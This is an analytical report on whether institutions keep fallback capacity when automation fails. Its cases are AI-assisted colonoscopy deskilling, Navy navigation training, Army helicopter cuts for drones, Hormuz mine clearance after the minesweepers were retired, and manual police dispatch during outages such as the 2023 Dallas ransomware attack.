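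An organisation loses a skill when it stops teaching newcomers, but trained people can also get worse at it. The best military evidence of this comes from aviation. Cunha and Dearth describe a 1990 study by Hammon and Horowitz of Marine Corps pilots who aimed their bombs manually. Pilots who had flown in the past seven days dropped bombs closer to the target than those who had not. Long experience also improved accuracy. Cunha and Dearth found no such effect of recent practice among the Navy's ship officers, but their data were limited because the Navy had recorded recent practice only in broad categories.

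In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied what happens when doctors start working with an AI system and then have to do without it. They followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

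Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't prove it. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without exposure to the software, so another change at the same time, such as a heavier workload, may explain the result. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, as tired officers do. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the analysis missed.

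Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill they had each practised in more than 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the software pointing things out. In that case, a few weeks without it might restore their performance, but the study didn't follow them long enough to find out. The difference matters for a fallback because an officer who has grown inattentive needs regular practice without the screen, while one who never learned to navigate needs a course and an instructor.

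### What the Navy teaches in 2026

The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* describes the Navy's Newport course for navigators and their assistants, which grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven in 2026. Students take the sun's height at noon with a sextant, learn the constellations in a planetarium and combine radar fixes with paper charts. They learn these manual methods before the Voyage Management System so that they can tell when the screen looks wrong. In April 2026 the Navy was also teaching celestial navigation to new quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who help navigate, according to DVIDS's *Surface Warfare Engineering School Command (SWESC) Great Lakes Trains Navy Quartermasters* (2026).

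The most useful change may be an order that ships practise celestial navigation whenever they cross the open ocean. It costs little and keeps graduates using the skill after the course ends. The course supervisor says graduates boast of navigating 3,000 miles without GPS, but he has an interest in promoting the course, and the Navy hasn't published how accurately they navigated.

Officers also practice ship-driving more than they used to. Goulette's *A new era of maritime excellence* (2026), written for the Navy's training command, reports that they now spend more than 800 hours in bridge simulators, up from about 300, and must pass ship-handling tests at set points in their careers. The 300 hours must cover more than an officer's first years, because GAO counted only 56 simulator hours in the two early courses that officers took before the 2017 collisions.

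More training hours should help, but it is too early to know how much. In 2019 the Navy repeated its check on 38 officers and found no improvement, though these officers had started before the new courses existed. Senior officials told GAO that it could take 16 years or more to learn whether the new training produces captains better at driving ships, so the Navy may not know before 2035.

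## The US Army trades helicopters and scouts for drones

"Divest to invest" means retiring existing equipment and units to pay for new ones. The US Navy gave up celestial navigation to save classroom hours, but the US Army is giving up whole helicopter units, partly because it expects drones to do some of their work. If the drones fail, the units that would have been the obvious fallback will be gone.

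Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army Transformation Initiative on 30 April 2025. The next day, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and the Army's top general, Randy George, published the first steps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026), Hegseth instructed the Army in a memo to reduce its crewed attack helicopter units and add swarms of cheap drones.

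### What the Army is cutting and buying

Air cavalry squadrons are helicopter units that scout ahead of other troops and can attack what they find. The plan removes one from each active combat aviation brigade, 11 in all, according to *The evolution of US Army Aviation* (Molinelli, 2025). The Army is also retiring its older attack helicopter, the AH-64D Apache, and keeping the newer AH-64E. The totals for aircraft and for the Army Reserve, its part-time force, come from *Army Plans to Cut Nearly 650 Crewed Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026).

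| What the Army is cutting | Numbers and dates |
|---|---|
| Air cavalry squadrons | One closed on 15 October 2025 and six on 15 December |
| AH-64D Apaches | Nearly 60% gone by April 2026 |
| Reserve helicopter brigades | Both of them, with 3,277 positions and 180 aircraft |
| All crewed aircraft | From 3,733 in fiscal 2025 to 3,086 in fiscal 2027, including 370 fewer Black Hawks and 234 fewer Apaches |
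| Purchases through fiscal 2029 | Black Hawks from 24 a year to none, Chinooks from nine a year to one |

The Apache figure comes from Breaking Defense's *Army making ‘significant headway’ in ATI aviation overhaul*, which adds that the Army renamed one of the seven closed squadrons as an aviation battalion, so at least that unit may have kept many of its crews. The Army Reserve loses 90% of its air power, a brigade commander said in Colorado Politics' *Colorado Springs to lose Army Reserve helicopter units as brigades shutter nationally* (2025). The Reserve keeps two battalions of small transport planes.

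For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Army sought to divest $4.9 billion of older and "ineffective" equipment and to spend $8.9 billion on the transformation, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s ‘Invest To Divest’ Strategy For Transformation Plan Includes $4.9 Billion*. The cuts would cover a little over half of the new spending.

Drones make up a small share of the Army's budget. The Army asked for about $804 million for small drones in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and about $1.27 billion for drone programmes in fiscal 2027, or 0.5 per cent of its total request of $252.8 billion that year. An unnamed official said in Defense One's *One year in, Army's transformation efforts are under fire* that helicopter money was also going to munitions, other new weapons and cyber capabilities. Some is going to another crewed aircraft, the MV-75, which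 takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The Army also wants 18,300 more soldiers in fiscal 2027, mainly for jobs such as air defence, artillery and stopping enemy drones. It is therefore replacing people with machines in reconnaissance, but not throughout the force.

### The Army's case

Russia's heavy helicopter losses in Ukraine led senior US officers to doubt that crewed helicopters could survive a similar war. "Pretty much anything that flies on that battlefield dies", the defence analyst Jeremiah Gertler told The War Horse. Drones are lost there in much larger numbers, but they are cheap and have no crew. If helicopters are easy to shoot down, they are also a poor fallback when an enemy jams the drones.

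Cost was also a problem for the Army, which had been developing both a new scout helicopter and the aircraft that became the MV-75. Officials said in GAO's March 2026 report, *Future Vertical Lift*, that buying both at once would have used up nearly the entire Army aviation budget. Army leaders said their analysis had found the scout helicopter only marginally better at reconnaissance than other systems under development, and much more expensive. They cancelled it in February 2024.

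Keeping old aircraft uses money the Army could spend on new ones. Major General Clair Gill, who commands the Army's aviation school, says savings from cutting AH-64Ds and air cavalry squadrons helped bring the MV-75 forward by a year, to 2030 (Herlick, 2026, *Maj. Gen. Gill outlines Army Aviation transformation at AUSA Luncheon*). He also calls crewed aircraft "indispensable", and the Army will still have more than 3,000 of them.

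A smaller fleet might even have more working helicopters. Army Under Secretary Michael Obadal said that typically less than 60% of crewed aircraft are fully ready for their missions, against a goal of 75%, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Seeks Aviation Readiness Changes as Accidents Rise*. At 60%, the fleet of 3,733 would have about 2,240 fully ready aircraft, while at 75%, the fleet of 3,086 would have about 2,315. To reach that goal, the Army would have to reverse a yearly decline in readiness.

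The loss of people may also be smaller than it sounds. *Army begins ‘talent panels’ to cut 6,500 manned aviation jobs* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Army was starting to move some 6,500 junior officers and warrant officers out of aviation. But Gill says in the U.S. Army's *Army Aviation Transforms with a Vision* that most of the 6,500 positions were already vacant and that the cuts affect about 1,600 people.

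The argument from Ukraine is strong for scouting and attack near the front but weaker for carrying troops and casualties further back. Black Hawks do that transport work, and their fleet is taking the largest cut. The War Horse also cites NATO experts who say Russian attack helicopters have become more effective since their crews changed tactics.

### Who scouts if the drones are jammed?

GAO found that a small group of senior leaders decided to cancel the scout helicopter in 2024, mainly because of long-term affordability. The cancellation freed about $7.3 billion over five years. About $4.7 billion of that was to go to Black Hawks and Chinooks, and only $300 million to a drone, the Future Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System. The Army has since planned to stop buying Black Hawks, some of which the cancellation was meant to fund.

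The plan for reconnaissance changed just as quickly:

1. In February 2024 the Army cancelled the crewed scout and planned to rely on the new drone, along with smaller ones launched from aircraft or the ground.
2. In June 2025 it ended the competition for that drone too. Officials told GAO that commercial drones were improving faster and could do a similar job.
3. Between October and December 2025 it closed seven air cavalry squadrons.

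The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked the Army to describe the technologies that could take over the squadrons' reconnaissance, "to ensure there are no capability gaps". The deadline was 15 February 2026, two months after the last of the seven squadrons closed.

Neither GAO nor the Congressional Research Service mentions any assessment of who or what would scout if an enemy jammed the drones, and the Senate committee didn't directly ask for one. The Army may have done this work in secret. Hegseth's memo told it to dominate the electromagnetic spectrum by 2027, but the Army would still need a plan for times when it is losing the contest over radio signals.

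A helicopter crew can keep looking when its data link fails, then fly back and report in person. Soldiers on foot can do the same more slowly, and a drone on a fibre-optic cable can keep sending video over a shorter distance. The Army will still have AH-64Es, which could do this work if commanders spared them from attack missions and their crews had practised scouting. The Army has several possible fallbacks for reconnaissance, but it hasn't publicly named one.

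### The critics' case

Members of Congress from both parties have complained more about the missing analysis than about the aim. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in June 2025, "We need to see your homework". Driscoll had estimated savings of $48 billion over five years, but the Congressional Research Service found no consolidated account of them in the budget. It also couldn't tell whether the commanders who would lead US forces in a war had any say. It suggested that Congress ask how the Army would measure success, since without such measures the plan might look like "transformation for the sake of transformation".

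Gill said in Defense News' *Army aviation charts new course as it grapples with surprise cuts* (2025) that some decisions were "not exactly what we had proposed" and that some cuts went deeper than the aviation branch had expected. He attributed this to Pentagon officials weighing aviation against other priorities, such as air defence.

Politics also seems to partly explain the Reserve's losses. The National Guard is a part-time force that state governors can call on, and Gertler points out that its helicopters also do search and rescue and disaster relief in their states. Congress has traditionally defended the Guard more strongly than the Reserve. Neither is evidence that the Reserve's helicopters would be less useful in a war.

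ROA, an association that campaigns for the Reserve, objects to losing the brigades because they evacuate casualties by air and no replacement will be available before 2030. It has an interest in saving the units, but the date is consistent with the Army's schedule for the MV-75. The Army has also resized its active medical evacuation units, and the Congressional Research Service says the effect on patients' survival isn't known.

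On 2 October 2026 the Army grounded about 400 of the AH-64E Apaches it is keeping, more than half of its whole Apache fleet, because of a faulty type of transmission. *Army grounds fleet of AH-64Es for second time in three months* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that an earlier grounding, in August, followed a crash that killed two pilots. In *Latest AH-64 Apache grounding likely to last months, officials say* (Seck, 2026), officials said the October grounding was likely to affect every squadron and last for months.

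This is a common-mode failure in a crewed fleet. The order didn't cover the AH-64D, but the Army had already disposed of most of those. The Senate committee supported the change to a single model for its savings. Flying one model saves money on parts and training, but it also leaves the Army more exposed to such failures.

### A budget illustration

A reserve unit can look like waste even when it is worth keeping. In a hypothetical example, a unit costs $100 million a year, a country needs it once in 50 years on average, and it averts a $10 billion loss each time.

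- **Expected benefit:** $10 billion ÷ 50 = $200 million a year
- **Cost:** $100 million a year
- **Benefit divided by cost:** 2

The unit is worth twice what it costs, but nobody needs it in 98% of years, and the budget records only the expense. The chance that nobody needs it during a five-year plan is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. An official who disbands the unit will therefore probably save $500 million and never see any harm from it. Rarely needed equipment, such as the minesweepers that the US Navy retired before the 2026 Hormuz crisis, is easy to cut for the same reason.

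Fifty years without needing the unit would be fairly weak evidence that it was a waste. If the country needed it only once in 150 years on average, the unit would be worth just two-thirds of its cost, and the chance of going 50 years without needing it would be 72%. But that chance would still be 36% if the country needed it once in 50 years on average.

The benefit also depends on whether the unit works when it is needed. If neglect halves the chance of that, the expected benefit falls to $100 million a year and the unit only breaks even. Cutting a unit's training can therefore remove most of the reason for keeping it.

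Real helicopters are harder to value than this example suggests, because the Army uses them all the time. The illustration fits only one of their possible roles, taking over when drones fail, which is the role least likely to appear in a budget.

### Why a disbanded unit takes so long to rebuild

Disbanding a unit is riskier because the Army can't quickly bring it back. If a factory is already running, the Army can order 50 helicopters as easily as five, and workers can build several at once. But a new mechanic needs ten years to gain ten years' experience, however much the Army pays.

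New pilots also need instructors who have flown for some years, and new mechanics need experienced ones to check their work. If a pilot needed two years of training and four years of flying before teaching others (invented figures again), a force with no instructors left would have to borrow some and wait six years for the first of its own.

Flight school also limits how fast the Army could revive a brigade. The Army trains about 1,250 pilots a year and expects its new programme to train between 800 and 1,500. A revived brigade would compete for those graduates with every existing unit, many of which already lack practice. ExecutiveGov reports that the Army had more accidents this year than three years ago despite flying 150,000 fewer hours, and that Obadal blamed crews' lack of flying time. GAO has linked the Chinook's poor readiness to shortages of parts and trained mechanics.

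The Army's aircrews are also dispersing. *Some Army pilots cut from flying can transfer to the Navy* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the Navy planned to take about 75 Army pilots. Those pilots will keep flying, but the Army would struggle to get them back. *The Army Reserve Is Gutting Aviation Units* (2025) describes thousands of reservists looking for new assignments after an abrupt order. Some will retrain and others will leave. Even if the Army kept their helicopters in storage, it would not have these crews ready to fly them.

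Equipment can also take a long time to get. The Army doesn't expect the MV-75 until 2030, and lawmakers fear that helicopter production lines won't recover if orders stop for a year or two. One reason is that a manufacturer, like the Army, has to find and train new people after letting skilled ones go.

### Second thoughts in 2026

On 12 May 2026 a Democratic congresswoman whose district includes the Black Hawk factory asked Hegseth about the cuts to helicopter purchases. He replied that the Pentagon was "taking another look". At the same hearing he said he wanted to restore money for the E-7, an Air Force radar plane, and that "we've shed" the "divest-to-invest mindset".

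He was talking about the Air Force, but Defense One notes that the remark seemed to contradict what the Army was still doing. An official told Defense One that Hegseth's office hadn't contacted the Army about any changes. Defense Daily's *Army Relooking At Its ‘Whole Aviation Transformation’ Plan, Acting Chief Tells Lawmakers* reports that a week after the hearing, General Christopher LaNeve, who became acting chief of staff after George's removal, told lawmakers that the Army was reviewing its "whole aviation transformation initiative".

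Six months later, the review has had little visible effect. Ryan's fleet figures, from a Congressional Research Service report of 23 November, still show the Army losing 647 crewed aircraft by fiscal 2027. Senate appropriators have accepted the reduced purchases of Black Hawks and Apaches but added six Chinooks, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators Back Army’s UH-60, AH-64 Cuts*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Prohibit Deactivation of the ECABs Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would deny the Army money to deactivate the Reserve brigades from fiscal 2027 to 2031. The House's annual defence bill would also restrict the closures. But LaNeve testified in May that the Army had already cut the brigades by half, and it planned to finish on 15 September. Congress can still forbid the closures, but it would then have to pay to replace the crews who have left.

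## Minesweepers retired before the 2026 Hormuz crisis

For decades the US Navy kept minesweepers in Bahrain to clear mines from the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed before the 2026 war with Iran. It retired the last four in September 2025. Within six months Iran was reportedly mining the strait, as the old ships were reaching Philadelphia for disposal. The Navy had to clear mines almost immediately after retiring the ships, whereas the Army hasn't yet fought a major war without the helicopters it gave up.

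US forces say they had cleared the main shipping lanes by late August 2026. They seem to have relied mainly on divers and uncrewed craft, and there is little public evidence that the old minesweepers or their replacements took part.

### Working inside and outside the minefield

Navies clear mines by hunting or sweeping. Minehunting crews search with sonar, inspect each suspicious object and destroy the mines one by one. Minesweeping ships or helicopters tow equipment through an area to cut mines loose or set them off without finding each one. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) compares hunting to pulling individual weeds and sweeping to mowing the grass.

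The right way to clear a mine depends on its type. According to *Flurry Of Navy Minesweepers Appear To Be Heading Toward The Middle East* (Trevithick, 2026), US officials believe Iran laid two types, both of which react to a passing ship's sound or magnetic field. The Maham 3 floats below the surface on a cable anchored to the seabed. The Maham 7 lies on the bottom, so a minesweeper has no cable to cut and has to trick the mine's sensors instead.

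The retired ships belonged to the Avenger class, which can both hunt and sweep mines. The Navy acquired 14 of them between 1987 and 1994, according to TWZ's *Navy’s Avenger Class Mine Hunters Have Left The Middle East For Good*. Each is 68 metres long and has a wooden hull covered in fibreglass, which disturbs the magnetic field much less than a steel hull, so the crew can work near or inside a minefield. Military Times (2026) reports that Avengers helped clear more than 1,000 mines off Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War.

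An Avenger's crew hunts mines by scanning the water with high-frequency sonar and sending out a tethered underwater vehicle to check what the sonar has found. The crew can then destroy the mine with a remotely detonated charge. To sweep moored mines, the ship tows cables fitted with cutters, and the crew destroys the mines once they are cut loose and float to the surface. The ship also tows devices that imitate the noise and magnetic field of a larger ship to make other mines explode early.

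All this is slow, and the wooden hull gives only partial protection. The Maritime Executive points out that the Maham 3 mine detects ships by sound, so even a non-magnetic hull can set it off.

The replacement is the littoral combat ship, a much larger aluminium warship designed for coastal waters. It stays outside the minefield and sends in uncrewed boats and a helicopter:

| Task | Avenger | Littoral combat ship |
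|---|---|---|
| Searching | The ship's own sonar | An uncrewed boat towing a sonar, and a helicopter with a laser that finds mines near the surface |
| Destroying a single mine | A remotely detonated charge | A small underwater vehicle that the helicopter releases and that destroys the mine |
| Sweeping | Cutters, noise-makers and magnetic gear behind the ship | Noise-makers and magnetic gear behind an uncrewed boat |
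| Position of the crew | In or near the minefield | Outside it |

People still do much of the work on the newer ship. The uncrewed boat follows a planned route, but an operator watches its camera and radar and can steer it around obstacles. The ship must keep the boat in its line of sight to stay in contact, which limits how far the crew can be from the mines.

### The replacement's test record

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, could not determine whether the new equipment worked. Its fiscal 2025 review, *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, explains that the Navy put the helicopter's laser and mine-destroying system into service in fiscal 2016 without the usual operational test. The Navy later supplied some data from normal use, but too little for DOT&E to reach a judgement. The Navy ran no operational tests of the whole package in fiscal 2024 or 2025 and told DOT&E that it did not intend to carry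 out the missing tests.

According to a public version of a 2016 report, the helicopter's system could not destroy most of the mines in the Navy's threat scenarios. In 2022 the office found that the sweeping system was available only 29% of the time, and it still rates the system "not operationally suitable".

Each ship carries two uncrewed boats. If each were ready 29% of the time and their failures were independent, at least one would be ready about half the time (1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.50). But both boats are launched by the same crane, which Military Times lists among several parts with no backup, so neither could launch if it broke.

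A leaked Navy briefing from around June 2025 describes similar problems. Spendley and Johnston report in *Demining Hormuz* that each mission needed over four hours of maintenance beforehand and another hour and a half to calibrate the equipment. On several missions the sonar recorded nothing, which the crews discovered only afterwards. One boat went out of control near Mexican waters, and its ship couldn't recover it. Their publisher's affiliated investment fund reported no position related to the article. The account is credible in any case because the criticism came from the Navy's own mine-warfare specialist.

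The package may still work in a war, since some of the test results are years old and the Navy may have fixed the faults. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, called the technology "a very good package", according to Navy Times (2026). Mike Sparks, a retired captain who once commanded one of the four Avengers, recalled that people had doubted those ships too before their crews proved them in the Gulf. That is a fair point about new equipment in general, but it is also a reason to keep the old ships until crews have had the same chance to prove the new ones.

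In June 2025 the Navy secretary certified that the new ships, together with the Navy's "expeditionary" mine-clearing forces, could take over from the Avengers in the Middle East. These forces are small teams with divers and underwater drones that don't need a specialised ship. The replacement plan therefore included divers from the start.

### From retirement to cleared lanes

The old and new ships overlapped in Bahrain for about four months:

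| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | USS Canberra, the first replacement ship, arrives in Bahrain |
| 25 September 2025 | The Navy holds a final ceremony for the four Avengers there |
| 9 January 2026 | Crews load the four onto a heavy-lift ship bound for the United States |
| 28 February | The US and Israel go to war with Iran |
| About 10 March | First reports that Iran is laying mines, and US forces strike 16 minelaying vessels |
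| 16 March | Canberra is in the Indian Ocean, and the other two replacement ships are in Malaysia |
| 11 April | US Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, announces the start of mine clearance |
| 23 April | Iran lays more mines, according to the Pentagon |
| 25 August | President Trump says the Navy has cleared all mines from the strait's international waters |
| 27 August | Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says his forces have cleared the main shipping lanes |

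The Navy could hardly have brought the four Avengers back in time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Four U.S. minesweeping ships long helped root out mines in Middle East* (2026) reports that they were heading for Philadelphia's docks in the same month that minelaying was first reported. A Navy official told Military Times that there were no plans to recommission any Avenger.

The replacement ships were also far from where they were needed when the reports came in. Trevithick calls their departure from Bahrain before the war a sensible precaution, but finds it unclear why the Navy sent two of them as far as South-East Asia when Iran was obviously likely to mine the strait.

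### Who cleared the mines

In *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, Schuler (2026) reports that Cooper credited Navy divers, Navy SEALs (the Navy's special forces) and air power from all the services. Cooper did not mention uncrewed craft or private companies.

Axios' *Trump* (2026) had given a different account two days earlier. Two US officials told Axios that Navy underwater drones had scanned the main lane and found more than 100 suspected mines, and that the military had hired private companies to remove or detonate them.

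*How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen, 2026) summarises a third version, reported by the Financial Times. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles with high-resolution sonar searched the seabed, mostly at night. When they found a suspected mine, divers could approach it in an inflatable boat and attach an explosive charge. The operation took about four months, with no reported US casualties.

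These accounts are compatible if machines did most of the searching and people dealt with many of the objects the machines found. Cooper was praising his own forces, which may be why he left out the contractors and the machines. How often a diver had to place the charge is less certain. The detailed description comes from Bill Hamblet, a retired captain who was explaining what usually happens. A mine-clearing expert told the Financial Times that underwater robots can also destroy mines. No public account breaks down the finds by diver, contractor and robot.

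Some of the new equipment was probably used without the ships that normally carry it. The Financial Times names the Common Uncrewed Surface Vessel, which the littoral combat ships use for minehunting. RedState's *Robot Boats, Sonar and SEALs* (2026), a partisan article that reprints parts of the newspaper's report, adds Hamblet's suggestion that some teams may have worked from USS Miguel Keith, a large floating base. Experts told PBS that crews could also use some mine-clearing equipment from land instead of from ships.

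The divers were a fallback for destroying mines but not for finding them. They could destroy a mine without the ship's crane or the helicopter system that had tested so badly, but a few divers couldn't have searched whole shipping lanes by hand in a reasonable time. If the sonar craft had failed, the obvious substitute would have been an Avenger with its own sonar and a trained crew, but the Navy had given up its Avengers in the Gulf.

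### Did any Avengers return?

The Navy still had four Avengers in Japan, and two of them may have gone to help. Ship-watchers saw USS Chief and USS Pioneer arrive in Singapore on 8 April 2026 and head west two days later. USNI News, a naval news service, reported that the Navy had sent them towards Central Command's area. Trump said on 12 April that "more traditional minesweepers" were coming. According to unconfirmed reports the next day, both ships were in Phuket, Thailand.

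There is no public confirmation that either one cleared a mine in the strait. According to Fabey's *US Navy forces must wait for 'uncontested environment' to clear mines*, Caudle told Congress on 12 May that a lot of mine-clearing capacity had "already been brought into theatre". He may have meant the Avengers, the littoral combat ships, the diving teams or all of them.

The role of the littoral combat ships is just as unclear. One of the three, USS Tulsa, was sailing west from Singapore in early April. But the Financial Times found that the three US ships that normally handle mine warfare in the Gulf had been elsewhere since at least early June, according to World Israel News' *Navy SEALs carried out secret operation in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Greek outlet Newsit's *Financial Times* says the finding came from tracking data, which is good but not conclusive evidence, because a warship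 can switch off its tracking signal. The ships could also have worked in the strait in April and May, but the Navy seems to have managed without them for roughly the last three months of the clearance.

### How many mines were there?

Estimates varied so much that it is hard to say how difficult the job was:

| When in 2026 | Who gave the estimate | Mines |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | "No clear evidence" of any |
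| March | US intelligence | About a dozen |
| April | Outside experts | Fewer than 100 laid |
| May | US intelligence | At least 10 identified |
| June | International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency | About 80 |
| June | US officials | None confirmed |
| Late August | US officials | 11 real mines among more than 200 objects removed |

Both intelligence estimates come from CBS News, and WDEF's *U.S. forces identified at least 10 mines in Strait of Hormuz* includes the May figure. NBC reported that nobody had confirmed a mine, according to a repost titled *US Military Hasn’t Identified A Single Confirmed Mine In Strait Of Hormuz*. The May figure is hard to reconcile with NBC's report, unless the officials in May counted objects they had spotted but nobody had yet inspected.

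The August count is the most detailed. It comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Axios. Interfax's *США убрали 11 мин из Ормузского пролива* reports that they said Iran had deployed only a few of the 11 mines properly. The count covers only the main shipping lane, so the agency's figure of 80 for several lanes could still be right. The officials also had a reason to make Iran's effort look weak. But the low count fits earlier reports that Iran had laid mines haphazardly from small boats and lost track of some. The Week's *Strait of Hormuz opening delayed because Iran can't find its own mines* (2026) attributes those reports to The New York Times.

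If the count is right, the teams dealt with about 18 objects for every real mine, so most of their work was ruling out harmless objects. They found a real mine about once every 12 or 13 days over the 138 days between the two announcements.

By early September, maritime authorities had not confirmed that any ship had hit a mine. The Financial Times cited only one confirmed mine sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that a supertanker had struck two mines at the end of August, but they had an interest in making the route seem dangerous.

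### The warnings that remained

Trump's announcement covered all the strait's international waters, while Cooper's covered only the established shipping lanes. Cooper also didn't say how many mines his forces had removed, as Kazianis (2026) notes in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*.

On the day of Cooper's announcement, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes. It said clearance was continuing and kept its overall threat level at "severe". Britain's maritime warning service still showed a mined area on its chart the next day.

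Iran can also lay new mines in a cleared lane, so a patrol or survey shows only whether the lane was safe at the time. On 30 August, US forces struck rocket launchers that the US military said were about to fire mines into the strait.

By the end of October, Cooper was saying the main routes remained clear. Gulf News' *US commander reveals what he saw — and did not see — in Hormuz* reports that more than 3,000 commercial ships had passed through with US support in six months. Iran's Revolutionary Guards dismissed the US claims about mine clearance and demanded proof, according to Republic World's *Strait of Hormuz Cleared of Iranian Sea Mines, Commercial Ships Sail Freely*. The growing traffic is better evidence than either side's statements, although ships can pass safely through a lane that still contains a few faulty mines.

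### A gap, or a sufficient replacement?

*The Mine Gap*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, argues that the retirement left a gap. It traces the problem to 2006, when the Navy closed its Mine Warfare Command and lost a senior officer whose main job was to argue for minesweepers. It adds that the US had come to rely on European allies for much of its mine clearing, and that by March 2026 the Navy had no reserve of mine-clearing ships. Spendley and Johnston cite an older estimate that clearing the strait could take up to 16 such ships. The Navy had seven, including the four Avengers in Japan.

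Neither the old ships nor their replacements were in the Gulf in March, but it is much harder to show that this gap delayed the clearance. Caudle testified in May that full-scale clearance was possible only in an "uncontested environment", and Army Recognition reports his view that none of the Navy's mine-clearing options works well under threat. That includes the Avengers, which are slow and carry only two heavy machine guns and two grenade launchers. If the Navy had kept them in Bahrain, it would probably have moved them out before the war, as it did their replacements.

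Mines also weren't the only thing keeping ships away, and more minesweepers would not have stopped Iran's missiles. In May the Navy began guiding merchant ships along a cleared path farther from Iran, according to CBS News' *To avoid risk of mines, Navy directs ships on path farther from* (2026). More than 500 ships used the southern route in the 30 days before Trump's announcement, and Iranian drones or missiles hit about 2% of them.

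The opposite reading is that uncrewed craft and divers were enough. They opened the main lanes under fire, apparently without losing anybody, and most of the people involved stayed out of the minefield for most of the search. The Avengers' crews would have faced more danger because they would have had to do the same search from inside it.

But 11 mines over four and a half months is a small test. Emma Salisbury's doubt remains open.

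Before the clearance began, a naval analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Michigan Public (2026) that the question was whether the new technology could work "over and over at the tempo that would be needed", not just once or twice. Iran had an estimated 2,000 to 6,000 mines and seems to have laid very few of them.

Neither reading can be settled, because no Avenger is known to have searched the same water under the same threat, so nobody can tell whether the old ships would have finished in two months or six. There is also no public record of the littoral combat ships doing the job as a complete system, so the clearance can't count as the operational test they never had. The US was able to clear the main lanes after retiring the four ships, but that doesn't show that the retirement did no harm or that the replacement would cope with a larger minefield.

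The Navy faces the same choice again in the Pacific. It plans to retire the four Avengers in Japan in the coming years, and DOT&E reports that it is preparing a separate certification for their replacement there. Kazianis estimates that China has up to 100,000 mines. Keeping the four ships until the new package passes its remaining tests would mean paying for crews and repairs on hulls more than 30 years old, but it would leave the Navy a second way to search for mines if the uncrewed boats fail.

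## Police and emergency dispatch on paper

Several US police forces lost their dispatch software between 2022 and 2026, went back to dispatching by hand, and kept answering calls. Manual dispatch needs a pencil, a radio and people who know what to write down, so it is much cheaper to keep than the special ships the US Navy needed for its old way of clearing mines.

Computer-aided dispatch is software that logs emergency calls, locates them and assigns police, fire and ambulance crews. Its failures are useful evidence about fallback capacity because they happen in peacetime and can last more than a week. They are a fairly easy test, though, because the software automates only coordination and people still do the policing.

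### One call, with and without the software

Suppose a woman calls to report a man breaking down her neighbour's door. With the software working, the call typically goes like this:

1. An operator types in the address, and the software places it on a map.
2. The entry appears at once on a dispatcher's screen, together with earlier incidents at the same address.
3. The dispatcher sees which patrol cars are free and nearby, picks one, and sends the details to the computer in the car.
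4. The officer uses that computer to check a name or number plate for warrants.
5. The software records the time of each step, and the officer's report joins the history of the address.

Without the software, people have to do each step by hand:

| Step | On paper | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the call | The operator writes down the address and the details | The automatic check of the location |
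| Passing it on | A runner carries the sheet to the dispatcher | Time, and a record that everyone can see at once |
| Choosing a car | The dispatcher asks by radio who is free and where | The live view of all units |
| Briefing the officer | The dispatcher reads out the sheet over the radio | The history of the address, unless somebody remembers it |
| Checking a person | The officer radios another agency, which searches its own computers | Direct access from the car |
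| Keeping a record | The officer reports by voice, and somebody writes it down | Automatic times and a searchable log |

Much of the evidence here comes from Suffolk County, New York, which lost its software in September 2022. Newsday's *Suffolk* reports that operators wrote out calls and had them carried to dispatchers elsewhere in the building. Officers couldn't run background checks from their cars and had to radio the state police, according to Police Magazine (2022). CNA (2025), a US research organisation, reports that officers also gave their incident reports by voice.

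Losing the location check is probably most dangerous for the caller, because a crew at the wrong address can't help them. For the officer, the most dangerous loss may be the address history. The software can show, before the officer knocks, that someone at the house threatened police with a gun last year, while a sheet of paper has only what the caller just said.

What else is lost depends on which connections fail with the dispatch software. After a 2023 cyberattack in Curry County, Oregon, the emergency centre could still take calls and use the radio. But the attack cut off warrant and number-plate checks and jail, probation and parole records, according to Pseftis in *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident*. Officers couldn't book people into the county jail.

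### Dallas, May 2023

Dallas is one of the largest cities to have gone back to paper. A criminal group called Royal got into its network on about 7 April 2023 and explored it for nearly four weeks. At 2:04 a.m. on 3 May, the group began encrypting the city's servers. This is called a ransomware attack, because the attackers demand money to unlock the data.

According to the City of Dallas's after-action report (2023), staff spotted a possible attack at 2:54 a.m. and made dispatch a priority at 9:35. At 11:10 they logged infections on critical public safety servers, and at noon they began rebuilding the dispatch servers. The city's chief information officer told council members that some systems were down because the city had switched them off to stop the ransomware from spreading.

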